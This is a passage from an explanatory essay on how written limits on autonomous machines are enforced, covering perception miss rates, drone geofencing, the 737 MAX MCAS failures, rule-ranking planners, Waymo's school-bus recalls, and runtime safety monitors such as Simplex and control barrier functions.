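Darkness helps a detector that looks for the light, but it hurt the detectors in *PaniCar*, which looked for the car. The lamp was smaller and weaker than those on most ambulances, so a full set of lights should be visible from further away. The researchers add that a few good images are enough to warn a driver. In tests with moving cars within about 50 metres, the detector found the light in over 90% of daytime images. Still, with this equipment, a limit written to apply "within 100 metres" would in practice apply only within about 40 metres by day.

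A limit that relied on this detector would also apply only to ambulances with their lights on. The detector's only category is "active blue light", so the researchers did not count an undetected parked ambulance with its lights off as a miss, though it would be one under a limit that protects ambulances. A siren could help when a building hides the vehicle, but *Looking and Listening Inside and Outside* (2026) reports that cars' learned perception systems largely do not use sirens from hidden vehicles.

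*SIREN-Bench* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a newer test set, simulates seven kinds of encounter with an emergency vehicle. The four lidar detectors tested on it did worst when other traffic moved aside to let the vehicle through. But the simulator labels every vehicle, including the ambulance, as "car", so the results show how an ambulance's passage disturbs the detection of vehicles in general, not how often the detectors miss ambulances.

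Evidence from public roads consists mostly of incidents. On 8 July 2026 the US vehicle regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), wrote to developers of driverless cars about cars that drove into active emergency scenes or failed to recognise flashing lights, flares, smoke, fire and traffic cones. NHTSA (2026) called this a "functional insufficiency". It also complained of cars that blocked ambulances and firefighters, which a car can do even after recognising them. The letter does not give the number of incidents or encounters, so nobody can calculate a miss rate from it.

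NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026), filed the same day, describes an empty Zoox robotaxi that met heavy smoke on 20 June. The smoke hid a fire scene with no cones around it. The car drove in, then braked hard while trying to steer away. Zoox recalled the software on all 105 affected vehicles and found no other event of the kind.

When a company cannot quickly improve a system's recognition, it can reduce how often the system encounters what it fails to recognise. NHTSA's *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (2026) records a Waymo recall of 3,871 vehicles in June. In November Waymo recalled its whole fleet of 4,488 vehicles after 11 further incidents in closed freeway lanes, none of which involved a collision or injury. Rivers (2026) reports in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* that the interim remedy is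 to keep the cars off freeways. The incident count does not separate cars that failed to detect a closure from cars that detected it but planned badly, but keeping the cars off freeways prevents both kinds of incident there.

### Altered stop signs

The failures described so far were accidents. In 2017 Kevin Eykholt, Ivan Evtimov and colleagues showed that someone could cause one deliberately by putting stickers on a stop sign so that a neural network classified it as a speed limit sign. Jiajun Lu and colleagues objected that a moving car's camera records a sign from many distances and angles, and that a detector would usually still recognise an altered sign from most of them. Both groups tested research models.

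In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tried such attacks on four commercially available car models. They designed their stickers using publicly available detectors, as an attacker without access to the car's software would. The stickers had no effect in 28 of 30 combinations of sign, attack and car, and worked every time in the other two. The overall success rate was 6.7%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the papers that had proposed the attacks.

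Part of the explanation is that the cars keep a detected sign in memory until they have passed it, so stickers must hide the sign at every look. If stickers have a 90% chance of hiding it at each look, and the looks are independent, they hide it for ten looks in a row only 35% of the time. But memory makes false signs more effective, since a fake with a 10% chance of being detected as real at each look is stored 65% of the time over the same ten looks. Lu and colleagues were therefore right that repeated looks help, at least against hiding. However, the same stickers are on the sign at every look, so the looks are not really independent, which may be why the attacks that worked at all worked every time.

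### What conformal prediction guarantees

Conformal prediction, a statistical method that Vladimir Vovk and colleagues developed, lets engineers bound the miss rate without understanding the network. Suppose they collect 999 images of ambulances, record the detector's confidence for each, and set the threshold at the lowest confidence in the collection. If the next ambulance comes from the same source as the others, each of the 1,000 is equally likely to have the lowest confidence, so the new one falls below the threshold with a probability of at most 1 in 1,000.

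With n calibration images and a tolerable miss rate α, the threshold is the k-th lowest confidence, where k is α(n + 1) rounded down. The probability of missing the next ambulance is then at most α. This holds for any detector, however badly designed, and for any distribution of its errors.

The bound is an average, though. If 1% of ambulances appear at night in heavy rain, the detector can miss a tenth of those and none of the others, and still meet the 0.1% target. Engineers can calibrate separately for rainy nights, but then they need 999 images of ambulances in those conditions.

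It is also an average over the possible collections of calibration images. A particular collection may contain no difficult ambulances, which makes the threshold too high. With 999 images, about one collection in twenty gives a true miss rate above 0.3%.

The guarantee covers only images "from the same source" as the calibration images, so it no longer holds if the machine moves to a city with different ambulances or encounters smoke that the calibration images lacked. Consecutive images of one ambulance do not count as separate examples, just as ten looks at it are not ten independent chances to detect it. The method also does not limit false alarms, so a poor detector meets the target by reporting ambulances almost everywhere, and the machine hardly moves. Even if every assumption holds, a 0.1% bound on the miss rate still allows 1,000 misses in a million encounters.

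### Maps and position fixes

A machine can follow a limit defined by place without recognising the place by its appearance. It estimates its position and looks it up on a stored map. Any error is then a distance, so designers can allow for it with a margin.

Suppose a sidewalk robot's position estimate has a standard error of 10 centimetres, and the software keeps the robot's edge an estimated 30 centimetres from the kerb. The robot is over the kerb only if the estimate is wrong by more than 30 centimetres, or three standard errors, in the dangerous direction. If the errors follow the bell-shaped normal distribution, the probability of this is 0.135%. In a million trips to the edge of the margin, the robot would be over the kerb about 1,350 times. A margin of 50 centimetres would reduce this to about 0.3 times.

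These numbers are sensitive to errors in the position fixes and the map. If tall buildings reflect the satellite signals and the standard error is 15 centimetres, the 30-centimetre margin fails 2.3% of the time. The map could instead show the kerb 20 centimetres too far out, which averaging more position fixes would not correct. Only 10 centimetres of margin would then remain, and it would fail 16% of the time.

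Margins can also conflict with other limits. The robot that pulled over to leave 90 centimetres for a wheelchair would leave only 60 if it had to stay 30 centimetres from the kerb, unless it chose the side away from the road.

The best-known limit of this type is geofencing in drones. Fortune (2015) explained that drones from the Chinese manufacturer DJI compared their satellite position with a map of no-fly zones and would not fly into them. The map could show an airport but not who had permission to fly there, so DJI let users with verified accounts unlock some zones. Temporary restrictions, such as those around a stadium during a match, also had to be added to the map in time.

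On 13 January 2025 DJI removed the hard blocks in the United States, after making similar changes in several European countries in 2024. Its restricted zones became "enhanced warning zones", where the pilot gets an alert but can keep flying. DJI (2025) argued that it had introduced geofencing voluntarily in 2013, when there were few formal rules, and that regulators now publish their own maps and hold the operator responsible. It also pointed to Remote ID, a signal that identifies a drone. Engadget's *DJI will no longer block US users from flying drones* quotes DJI's policy chief, Adam Welsh, as saying that Remote ID gives authorities "the tools needed to enforce existing rules".

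Critics doubted that a warning would be enough. The Droning Company's *DJI Removes No-Fly Zones* (2025) noted that pilots can bypass the warning, and cited the collision of an unauthorised DJI drone with a firefighting aircraft over Los Angeles. The collision supports the critics' view that some pilots ignore restrictions, but it happened on 9 January, four days before DJI removed the blocks, so the removal did not cause it and the old geofence had not prevented it.

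DJI's argument is partly persuasive where a pilot can hear the warning and be held responsible for ignoring it. But Remote ID helps the authorities find that pilot, perhaps after the damage is done, whereas a block acts before the drone enters a restricted area. DJI withdrew a working limit through an app update, and did not say that the position fixes or the blocking had stopped working. Anyone relying on such a limit therefore also relies on the manufacturer to keep it.

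### Signals from the protected object

If an ambulance broadcasts its position, the machine doesn't have to recognise it. The miss rate then depends largely on how many ambulances have a working transmitter. If one in ten doesn't, relying on broadcasts alone misses 10% of ambulances, a hundred times as many as the detector in the first example. But transmitter failures have little to do with the smoke or glare that can affect the detector. If the two kinds of failure are unrelated, using both sources misses 0.1 × 0.001 of ambulances, or 100 in a million, compared with 1,000 for the detector alone. The benefit is smaller if the ambulances without transmitters are mostly old ones with unfamiliar paintwork, because the detector is more likely to miss those too.

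A machine built to stop for a signal will also stop for a false one. That would be a nuisance on a sidewalk, and in war it would give people an incentive to fake the signal, as they have with the painted emblems that protect medical vehicles. Remote human assistants also make mistakes, and one has given a robotaxi a wrong answer about a school bus.

### One sensor on the Boeing 737 MAX

A condition can also be a plain measurement, which doesn't require interpreting images or defining ambiguous words. The flight-control software of the Boeing 737 MAX used the angle of attack, which is the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. An aircraft can stall if this angle is too large. Boeing had given the MAX larger engines and mounted them further forward, which changed how it handled at high angles. To compensate, Boeing added software called MCAS, which pushed the nose down when the measured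 angle was too high, the flaps were up and the autopilot was off.

The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, one on each side of the nose, but MCAS used only one of them on each flight. According to the 2019 final report on Lion Air flight 610 by Indonesia's National Transportation Safety Committee, mechanics had fitted a replacement sensor that read about 21 degrees too high. On the next flight, MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down until the crew switched off the electric motor it used, and they landed safely. On the following flight, flight 610 on 29 October 2018, another crew countered the software more than 20 times before losing control. All 189 people on board died.

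On 10 March 2019 the same software contributed to the crash of Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, which killed 157 people. MCAS was using the left sensor. Ethiopia's preliminary report records that this sensor's reading jumped to 74.5 degrees shortly after take-off, while the right sensor's reading never exceeded 15.3 degrees.

In both accidents the code worked as written, but it responded to a condition that did not exist. It read the sensor repeatedly, and each reading contained the same error. The pilots could not end the cycle by adjusting the trim, because MCAS could start again five seconds after they stopped. The Indonesian investigators listed nine contributing factors, including the reliance on one sensor, the faulty calibration and Boeing's assumptions about how quickly pilots would respond. The US House transportation committee's 2020 report also criticised those assumptions and the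 regulator's oversight of Boeing.

Boeing's revised software compares the two sensors and keeps MCAS off if they differ by 5.5 degrees or more. MCAS can also act only once each time the angle rises too high, and the pilots can always overpower it. A disagreement between two sensors shows that one is wrong but not which one, so the software has to keep MCAS off. This works because the MAX can fly without MCAS. Switching off the limit on a weapon whose two ambulance detectors disagree would be dangerous, because the weapon could then fire.

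## When one rule overrides another

A robot can recognise everything around it correctly and still be unable to obey all its rules. On a narrow sidewalk, the delivery robot that met a wheelchair user could not both leave a gap and stay out of the road. The planner needs a way to choose which rule to break, and that method determines whether a rule meant as a limit works as one.

### Weights and rankings

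One widely used method is a weighted sum. For each candidate plan, the planner measures how badly the plan breaks each rule (v), multiplies that by a weight for the rule's importance (w), and adds up the results:

cost = w₁ · v₁ + w₂ · v₂ + ...

The robot chooses the plan with the lowest total penalty. Suppose a van blocks the sidewalk, and the company has made no exception that would let its robot use the road. The company penalizes a second in the road 100 times as heavily as a second of delay. Going around the van takes six seconds in the road, which counts as much as ten minutes of delay, so the robot waits if it expects the van to move sooner than that.

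| Plan | Seconds in the road | Seconds of delay | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go round the van | 6 | 0 | 600 |
| Wait 5 minutes for the van to leave | 0 | 300 | 300 |
| Wait 15 minutes for the van to leave | 0 | 900 | 900 |

If the robot predicts that the van will leave in five minutes, it waits. If it predicts fifteen, it drives into the road, because the penalty for delay under the minor rule exceeds the penalty for leaving the sidewalk under the major one. The switch comes at ten minutes, a figure that nobody at the company chose. A weight of 1,000 would only postpone it to 100 minutes, and further minor rules would bring it forward. If cooling food also adds a penalty of one point per second, the switch comes at five minutes.

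Under a strict ranking, the planner compares the plans on the top rule alone and uses the next rule only to break a tie. Engineers call this a lexicographic order, because dictionaries order words the same way, by the first letter and then by the second. The robot would spend six seconds in the road if it went round and none if it waited, so it waits.

It also waits if the van stays until Monday. That may be what the company wants, but strict ranking has stranger results when every plan breaks the top rule. Suppose roadworks have closed the sidewalk, and the robot can choose between a route with 6.0 seconds in the road and one with 5.9 seconds that takes 20 minutes longer. It takes the longer route to spend a tenth of a second less in the road. When measurements are this fine, plans hardly ever tie, so the lower rules hardly ever matter. Rounding to whole seconds would make these two routes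 tie, but routes with 5.4 and 5.6 seconds would still round to different numbers.

A large enough weight has the same effect as a ranking if the minor violations have a maximum size. If delay never exceeds an hour (3,600 seconds) and the planner counts road time in whole seconds, any weight above 3,600 on road time makes even one second in the road count for more than the longest delay. If road time can also reach an hour, a third rule above these two needs a weight of about 13 million. An inspector who finds weights in a planner therefore can't tell whether minor rules can outweigh major ones without knowing how large the minor violations can get.

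### Rulebooks

Strict ranking also requires someone to rank every pair of rules, even pairs on which nobody has a firm view. *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019) proposed a looser scheme called a rulebook, in which some rules outrank others and some pairs have no ranking. The researchers were using it on self-driving cars at the company nuTonomy.

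Each rule is a function r that gives every possible outcome x a number r(x), which is zero if the outcome obeys the rule and larger the worse the violation. An outcome includes the movements of the car and everyone else on the road. The choice of number matters most when the car can't avoid breaking the rule. If a speed limit of 45 km/h scores 0 for obeyed and 1 for broken, a car that has to exceed it briefly gets the same score whether or not it slows down again. Censi and colleagues suggest counting the time spent above the limit, perhaps multiplied by the excess speed. For collisions with people, they suggest the kinetic energy transferred to human bodies, so that a car that can't avoid hitting someone still brakes.

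The planner then treats outcome x as at least as good as outcome y if, for every rule that x breaks more badly than y does, there is a higher-ranked rule that x breaks less badly. If the rules form a single order from top to bottom, this is the same as strict ranking.

Censi and colleagues work through a car that finds an obstacle in its lane and has four possible paths:

| Path | Blocked by the obstacle | Too close to the obstacle | Crosses the lane boundary | Length |
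|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | Yes | Yes | No | Shortest |
| b | No | Yes | No | Second shortest |
| c | No | No | Yes | Second longest |
| d | No | No | Yes | Longest |

Their rulebook ranks "don't get blocked" highest and "keep the path short" lowest. The rules about clearance and lane-keeping are in between, with neither ranked above the other. Path a comes last because it breaks the top rule, and path c beats path d because it is shorter and otherwise equal. The rulebook does not rank b against c, since b is worse on clearance, c is worse on lane-keeping, and no higher rule separates them. If a developer ranks lane-keeping above clearance, the car takes path b and squeezes past within its lane, whereas the opposite ranking makes it take path c and cross the boundary.

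The developers have to settle every such pair of rules before the car drives, but they can do so in stages and record each decision. Censi and colleagues think national regulations should ideally set the priorities after public discussion. They also prove which changes to a rulebook preserve the preferences it already expresses. A developer can safely rank two unranked rules, combine rules of equal rank into a weighted sum, or add a new rule below all the others. Adding a rule anywhere else may reverse an earlier decision.

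Censi and colleagues deliberately left outright prohibitions out of rulebooks, however, because a car may face only bad options and must still pick one. The closest thing to a limit is the top rule, which the car breaks only if every available plan breaks it. The car breaks a lower rule whenever obeying it would mean a worse violation of a higher one. In one of their examples, the car crosses a double solid line to avoid a collision.

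Another of their examples is more contentious. The car must either hit an object in its lane or swerve into an oncoming vehicle. The rulebook puts avoiding collisions that would be the car's fault ahead of avoiding those that a third party causes, so the car stays in its lane and hits the object. Read strictly, this ranking makes a scrape that is the car's fault worse than a fatal crash that is someone else's. Many people would reject that, but they can see it in the rulebook and argue about it, which is harder with a table of weights.

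Censi and colleagues add that a car can learn minor settings from data, such as how much room to leave around an obstacle, "without ever compromising safety", because the safety rules stay at the top of the ranking. The ranking does prevent a learned preference from overriding a safety rule, but the planner applies it to predicted outcomes. If the software wrongly predicts that a pedestrian will stay on the kerb, a plan that will hit the pedestrian shows no violation of the collision rule. *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty* (2026) extends the method to uncertain outcomes, which should help when the software detects that its prediction is uncertain.

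### Waymo's cars and stopped school buses

A change in prediction can also make two rules conflict when they rarely had before. Waymo says this happened to its robotaxis in the autumn of 2025. American drivers generally have to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arm out, and stay stopped until it has finished loading or unloading.

On 22 September 2025 a driverless Waymo car in Atlanta approached the right side of a stopped school bus from a side street. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the car stopped, then steered round the front corner of the bus, passed close to students getting off, and drove along the bus's whole left side, past the stop arm. The regulator learned of this from the media and opened an investigation on 17 October. Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week, and NHTSA judged it highly likely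 that similar incidents had already happened.

Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed on 10 December, explains the cause. The cars had features that kept them from holding up "priority vehicles", which included public and school buses. When a car was yielding to a school bus, the software sometimes calculated that the car might be impeding that bus or another priority vehicle. The car then set off again to get out of the way while the bus's lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out.

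These features already existed, but the fault appeared only with the software release of 20 August 2025, which Waymo deployed broadly in mid-September. That release changed how the software predicted what other road users intended to do. The report does not mention any change to the duty to stop for school buses or to the features about priority vehicles. The old software seems to have seldom predicted that a waiting car would impede anyone, so the two requirements seldom conflicted and their order made no difference. The new predictions made the order matter, and the order was wrong. The proof by Censi and colleagues that certain changes are safe would not have helped, because it covers changes to the rules, not to the predictions that feed them.

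The first case that Waymo traced to the fault was also on 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and then drove on before the stop arm had retracted. Engineers investigating a rise in such events found the cause in October. On 30 October a safety committee decided to release a correction ahead of the normal schedule, and Waymo installed it on all affected cars between 5 and 17 November. The recall covered 3,067 driving systems, all of which had been updated by the time Waymo filed the report. Waymo linked the fault to 12 citations, all between 25 September and 14 November, and to no collisions.

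The school district in Austin, Texas, counted more violations using cameras on its buses. Austin ISD's *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025), a letter of 20 November, lists 19 since the start of the school year, or about 1.5 a week. Five happened after 5 November, when Waymo assured the district in writing that software updates were in place. In one, a car drove past a bus moments after a student had crossed in front of the car, while the student was still in the road. Some of the five may have involved cars without the correction, since Waymo did not finish installing it across its fleet until 17 November.

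The district demanded that Waymo keep its cars off the roads from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. until it could guarantee that they would obey the law. In an email, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, the head of NHTSA's defects office asked Waymo whether it had complied and whether it would file a recall (Topka, 2025). Waymo announced the recall on 5 December but declined to suspend service. It believed that its recent fixes were sufficient, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

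### A wrong answer from Michigan

On the morning of 12 January 2026, in clear weather, a school bus stopped on a five-lane street in Austin to pick up students. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop for it. According to *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report from the National Transportation Safety Board, the car sent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" to remote assistance, a service in which people advise driverless cars from a distance. An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The car drove past the bus while both stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus during the stop, four of them before the Waymo car.

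Waymo had installed its correction two months earlier, and nothing in the NTSB's account suggests that the car moved to avoid impeding other road users. The car stopped when it should have, then set off after a human told it that the school bus's signals were not active. Giving the school-bus rule top priority would not have prevented this, because the rule no longer applied once the software treated the signals as inactive.

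A different design of remote assistance might have prevented the incident. Waymo could let an agent tell a moving car to stop for a bus but not overrule signals that the car's own software has detected. Cars would then sometimes get stuck behind a parked bus that the software had misread, and nobody could release them, although releasing stuck cars is much of the reason for having remote assistance. The preliminary report does not state how the car's detector classified the lights or why the agent gave that answer.

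In *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), sent on 3 December, NHTSA asked Waymo for the criteria that the car or a remote assistant uses to decide whether a car may pass a stopped school bus, and for the number of times each car had encountered one. The recall report that Waymo filed a week later contains neither the criteria nor the number of encounters.

### The recall query

On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened recall query RQ26006, covering 2,895 vehicles, to examine whether the recall had fixed the problem. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), which quotes the opening document, reports that "a majority" of the incidents NHTSA had identified came after 17 November 2025, the day Waymo finished installing the correction. The total number of incidents is confidential. NHTSA will assess the remedy and look for the causes of the later incidents,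 according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). The agency has not found that the remedy failed.

Waymo replied that it had made "significant improvements" to its cars' behaviour around school buses and had "received no citations since March". It will answer NHTSA's questions and favours further discussion of how recalls should work for software that changes over time (St-Pierre, 2026, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*).

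NHTSA's statement and Waymo's are compatible. The correction was complete about nine weeks after the fault could first cause incidents, and NHTSA could learn of more for nearly a year afterwards. If 20 incidents had occurred in the nine weeks and 21 in the following 50 weeks, a majority would have come after the correction even though the weekly rate had fallen by four fifths.

Austin's figures suggest a drop of roughly that size. The district had counted 19 violations by 20 November. Education Week (2026) reported 23 by late January, some of them after the software update, and The Texas Tribune (2026) reported 25 tickets by early March. The rate fell from about 1.5 a week to about 0.4, although the winter holiday accounts for part of the drop. The correction probably helped, but if the rule was "never pass a stopped school bus", the cars were still breaking it every two or three weeks in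 Austin alone.

The absence of citations since March suggests that violations have stopped in Austin, where cameras on the buses record passing cars. It is weaker evidence elsewhere, because a violation leads to a citation only if a camera or a police officer records it. The first case that Waymo traced to the fault, in September 2025, did not lead to a citation.

Human drivers also pass stopped school buses. When NewsNation's *Waymo vehicles illegally pass school buses 19 times this year, videos show* reported the first 19 Waymo cases, the Austin district had mailed more than 6,700 school-bus citations since August. Waymo's safety board considered how often human drivers do this before it decided on the recall. The comparison can help show how much danger the cars added, if Waymo's share of the traffic is known, but not whether the cars had a limit that worked.

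### Did a written rule fail?

A sceptic about written limits could cite this case. The law on school buses is clear and Waymo designed its cars to obey it, but they drove past the buses. An update to a different part of the software undid the rule, and the first correction did not end the violations.

The filings do not support a conclusion that strong, because they do not disclose which parts of the system engineers coded and which parts training produced. Waymo's report refers to "features" that avoid impeding priority vehicles, which could mean either code or behaviour that a network learned from examples. If the cars stopped for buses only because a learned policy usually did so, the violations are evidence about learned behaviour. If engineers wrote both rules, the code worked as written, but the engineers had ordered the rules wrongly or not at all. People can make that mistake in any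 written specification, though a reviewer can at least check an order that is written down.

The opposite reading is that the cars lacked an enforced rule at the top of the ranking. Such a rule is short. With H for "the car is halted" and Û for "the software reports a school bus with active signals":

G ((H ∧ Û) → X H)

The formula means that a halted car stays halted for as long as the software reports an active school bus. If a separate component had checked every plan against this formula, a mistaken prediction about impeding the bus could not have moved the car. This would have required the software to keep recognising the bus, and Waymo's description of cars that set off "while yielding to the school bus" suggests that it usually did. This reading fits the fault behind the recall much better than the sceptic's does.

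In January, the agent's answer would have made Û false if the software treats such an answer as final. NewsNation also reports videos of Waymo cars that did not stop for the bus at all. The formula does not cover those cars because they never halted. A missed detection could explain why they did not stop. NHTSA has not yet established what caused the incidents that followed the correction.

An absolute rule would also keep a car stopped for a school bus when a fire engine is behind it, and NHTSA has separately complained about driverless cars that block emergency vehicles. Waymo presumably added the features about priority vehicles to prevent this. Someone has to decide whether a fire engine justifies an exception, and any exception would depend on the same predictions that went wrong in September.

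Waymo's description of the fix does not make clear how firm the new rule is. The updated software "does not prioritize moving to avoid impeding vehicles" over staying stopped for an active school bus. Engineers could achieve that with a strict ranking, or by giving the school-bus rule a larger weight. With a larger weight, the cars would set off less often, but a strong enough prediction that they were in the way could still override the school-bus rule.

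## Enforcing the limit while the machine runs

A rule that keeps a stopped car from moving is fairly easy to enforce, because a component only has to refuse commands to set off. But most limits apply to machines that are already moving, and brakes take time to work. Ferrando, Luckcuck and Ribeiro (2026) point out in *Predictive Varanus* that an ordinary monitor, which compares a machine's behaviour with its limit during operation, detects a violation only after it has happened. Such a monitor is good enough for logging violations, but to prevent one, a monitor has to act while the machine can still avoid it.

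### The stopping margin and the safe set

Suppose a sidewalk robot heads straight for the kerb. The distance it needs to stop is:

distance = v × reaction time + v² / (2a)

Here v is the robot's speed and a is its deceleration, the speed that the brakes remove each second. The first term is how far the robot rolls before the brakes act. The second is how far it rolls while braking, which takes v/a seconds at an average speed of v/2. The reaction times and decelerations below are plausible values, not measurements of particular machines.

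| | Sidewalk robot | Car, dry road | Car, wet road |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | 1.5 m/s | 15 m/s | 15 m/s |
| Reaction time | 0.2 s | 0.5 s | 0.5 s |
| Deceleration | 2 m/s² | 6 m/s² | 3 m/s² |
| Distance before the brakes act | 0.30 m | 7.5 m | 7.5 m |
| Distance while braking | 0.56 m | 18.75 m | 37.5 m |
| Total | 0.86 m | 26.25 m | 45 m |

A robot half a metre from the kerb and moving towards it at 1.5 m/s is still wholly on the sidewalk, so it has not yet broken its limit. But it needs 0.86 metres to stop, so it will end up in the road unless it can swerve. At 1 m/s it would need only 0.45 metres and could stop in time.

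A monitor that checks only the robot's position would treat these two cases alike. It must also check whether the robot is in the safe set, which is the set of states from which it can still avoid breaking the limit. A state includes the robot's position, its speed and anything else that affects its motion. For a robot that can only brake, the safe set contains every state in which the kerb is at least the stopping distance away.

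A robot that can also steer can escape from more states, so its true safe set is larger. Designers often settle for a smaller set that they can calculate. The robot then sometimes stops when it doesn't need to, but it stays within the limit. If the calculated set wrongly includes states with no escape, the robot is no longer guaranteed to stay within the limit.

### A simple controller behind a complicated one

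The Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s, uses the safe set to make an untrusted controller usable. The main controller does the machine's job and may be a neural network that nobody can verify. A much simpler backup controller only has to keep the limit. A monitor decides which of them is in charge, in a cycle that repeats many times a second:

1. Sensors report the machine's position and speed.
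2. The main controller proposes a command.
3. The monitor calculates the worst state that the machine could reach before the next check.
4. If the backup controller could still keep the limit from that state, the machine carries out the proposed command.
5. Otherwise, the backup controller takes over.

The sidewalk robot's backup controller can simply brake. If the monitor checks ten times a second, the robot can roll 15 centimetres between checks, so the monitor must switch to the backup when the kerb is about 1.01 metres away instead of 0.86.

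Slagel, White and colleagues, in *A Verification Framework for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous UAS*, used software that checks proofs to work out what engineers have to show about such a system. The machine has to start in a state that obeys the limit and that the monitor or the backup controller can handle. After that, each part has its own requirement:

- **Main controller:** engineers need only a bound on what it can do between checks, such as a top speed.
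- **Monitor and switching rule:** whatever the main controller does between checks, the machine must still obey the limit, and if the monitor then switches, the backup controller must be able to cope with the state it inherits.
- **Backup controller:** from every such state, it must keep the limit for as long as it is in charge.

If the system is designed to return control to the main controller, engineers must also show that the monitor's condition for letting the main controller run holds again at the moment of return. Otherwise the system could switch back while the main controller should still be overridden.

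The design is attractive for learned policies because its proof does not depend on the main controller performing well. The proof remains valid after someone retrains the network, provided the bound still holds.

Slagel and colleagues give the example of a drone that must keep a minimum distance from another drone ahead of it. The formula printed in their paper for the extra margin appears to contain a mistake. For a drone that follows a hovering leader, flies at up to 10 m/s, brakes at 5 m/s² and checks once a second, the formula gives 7.5 metres, but braking alone takes 10 metres. A computer-checked proof covers the formula in the proof software, so the guarantee doesn't apply if an engineer programs a drone with a different version from the paper.

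The switching rule also determines how much the backup controller interferes, and a rule that is too cautious would keep the main controller from doing its job. *A Barrier Certificate-Based Simplex Architecture for Systems With Approximate and Hybrid Dynamics* derives the rule automatically from a proof that the backup controller is safe. In simulations of local power grids run by neural networks, the system took control from an unsafe network an average of only a few control cycles before a violation would have occurred. The safety guarantee also held when attackers manipulated the network, and when the model of the grid was only approximate but had a known maximum error.

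### Checking the backup plan instead of the backup controller

Proving that a backup controller is safe can be difficult. It is simple for braking in a straight line, but engineers have no general method for building a proven backup controller when the equations are complicated, as they are for a turning aircraft. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) describes a design that avoids this problem by checking each backup plan during operation. The program that produces the plans therefore doesn't have to be correct, and it can be a neural network too.

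In each cycle, the main controller proposes one command, and the backup controller adds further commands that should bring the machine to safety, for example by steering a car to the roadside and stopping it. The monitor simulates this whole plan. If the simulated machine stays within the limit throughout and ends in a state where it can stay safe forever, the monitor stores the plan and the real machine carries out its first command. If the plan fails or the simulation takes too long, the machine carries out the next command of the last plan that passed.

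The machine starts with a safe plan, and the monitor replaces it only with another safe plan, so the machine always has one. This proof depends on the monitor and its model of how the machine moves, not on either controller.

This proof would also hold for a monitor that rejected every new plan. Mehmood and colleagues therefore prove a second result, about performance. The main controller stays in charge throughout if three conditions are met: the machine could recover from each of that controller's commands, the backup controller finds a safe plan whenever one exists, and the monitor accepts every safe plan.

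The researchers tested the design on simulated robots that started around a circle and had to cross to the opposite side without coming within 1.7 units of each other. They deliberately weakened the controllers by cutting their calculations short. In a run with 12 robots, the monitor rejected the proposed plan ten times. All the robots arrived, and no two came closer than 1.724 units. In a run with seven robots, the backup controller itself produced a plan with crossing paths, and the stored plan kept the robots apart.

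The other test used simulated F-16 fighters that flew towards the centre of a circle. Their backup controller was a set of neural networks compressed from a collision-avoidance system for drones. The designers of that system had mostly analysed it with two aircraft. The monitor required the fighters to stay at least 1,500 feet (457 metres) apart.

| Aircraft | Closest approach, original system | Closest approach, black-box Simplex |
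|---|---|---|
| 3 | 175 ft | 1,602 ft |
| 4 | 5,342 ft | 1,600 ft |
| 15 | Collision | 1,500.5 ft |

With four aircraft, the original system was safe but sent them on long detours. Black-box Simplex let them fly closer to their intended straight lines. So a filter can improve performance if the alternative is a controller that intervenes too early.

The half-foot margin with 15 aircraft is less reassuring. The monitor checked the plans with the same equations that the simulation used to fly the aircraft, so its predictions had no modelling error. A gust of wind could easily use up that margin, although the aircraft would still be much farther apart than the 500 feet that defines a near miss. For the robots, Mehmood and colleagues also calculated every position that sensor errors or small disturbances could produce, which took about two milliseconds for seven robots.

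Time is a tighter constraint for the aircraft. A laptop could simulate one of them about 55 times faster than real time, and the system chose new commands every two seconds. If the laptop had to simulate all 15 in that time, it could cover only about seven seconds of flight for each, whereas the aircraft need nearly two minutes to cross the circle. Giving each aircraft its own processor would fix this. If a calculation runs late, the aircraft stay safe by following their stored plans, though they make less progress.

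### Slowing down on the way to the edge

Simplex changes controllers abruptly. A control barrier function allows a filter to correct the main controller gradually instead. It is a number h that is positive inside the safe set, zero at its edge and negative outside. The filter permits only commands that satisfy:

dh/dt ≥ −αh

The left side is the rate at which h changes, and α is a positive constant the designer picks. The machine may approach the edge, but must do so more slowly as it gets nearer. At the edge, h is zero, so h may not fall further.

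To see why this keeps the machine inside, multiply h by e^(αt), which grows with time, and take the rate of change:

d/dt (e^(αt) · h) = e^(αt) · (dh/dt + αh) ≥ 0

The bracket cannot be negative, because the condition says so. The product therefore never falls below its starting value, which is h(0), and so:

h(t) ≥ h(0) · e^(−αt)

The right side shrinks towards zero but never reaches it. A machine that starts inside the safe set stays there.

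For a robot heading for the kerb, let h be the remaining distance d. If the robot's speed towards the kerb is v, then dh/dt = −v, and the condition becomes v ≤ αd. With α = 1 per second, the robot may travel at up to 1.5 m/s when the kerb is 1.5 metres away, and up to 0.5 m/s when it is 0.5 metres away. The filter passes on any proposed speed up to αd and replaces a higher one with αd. If the robot can also steer, the filter solves a small optimization problem in each cycle. It picks the command closest to the proposal from those that satisfy the condition for every limit.

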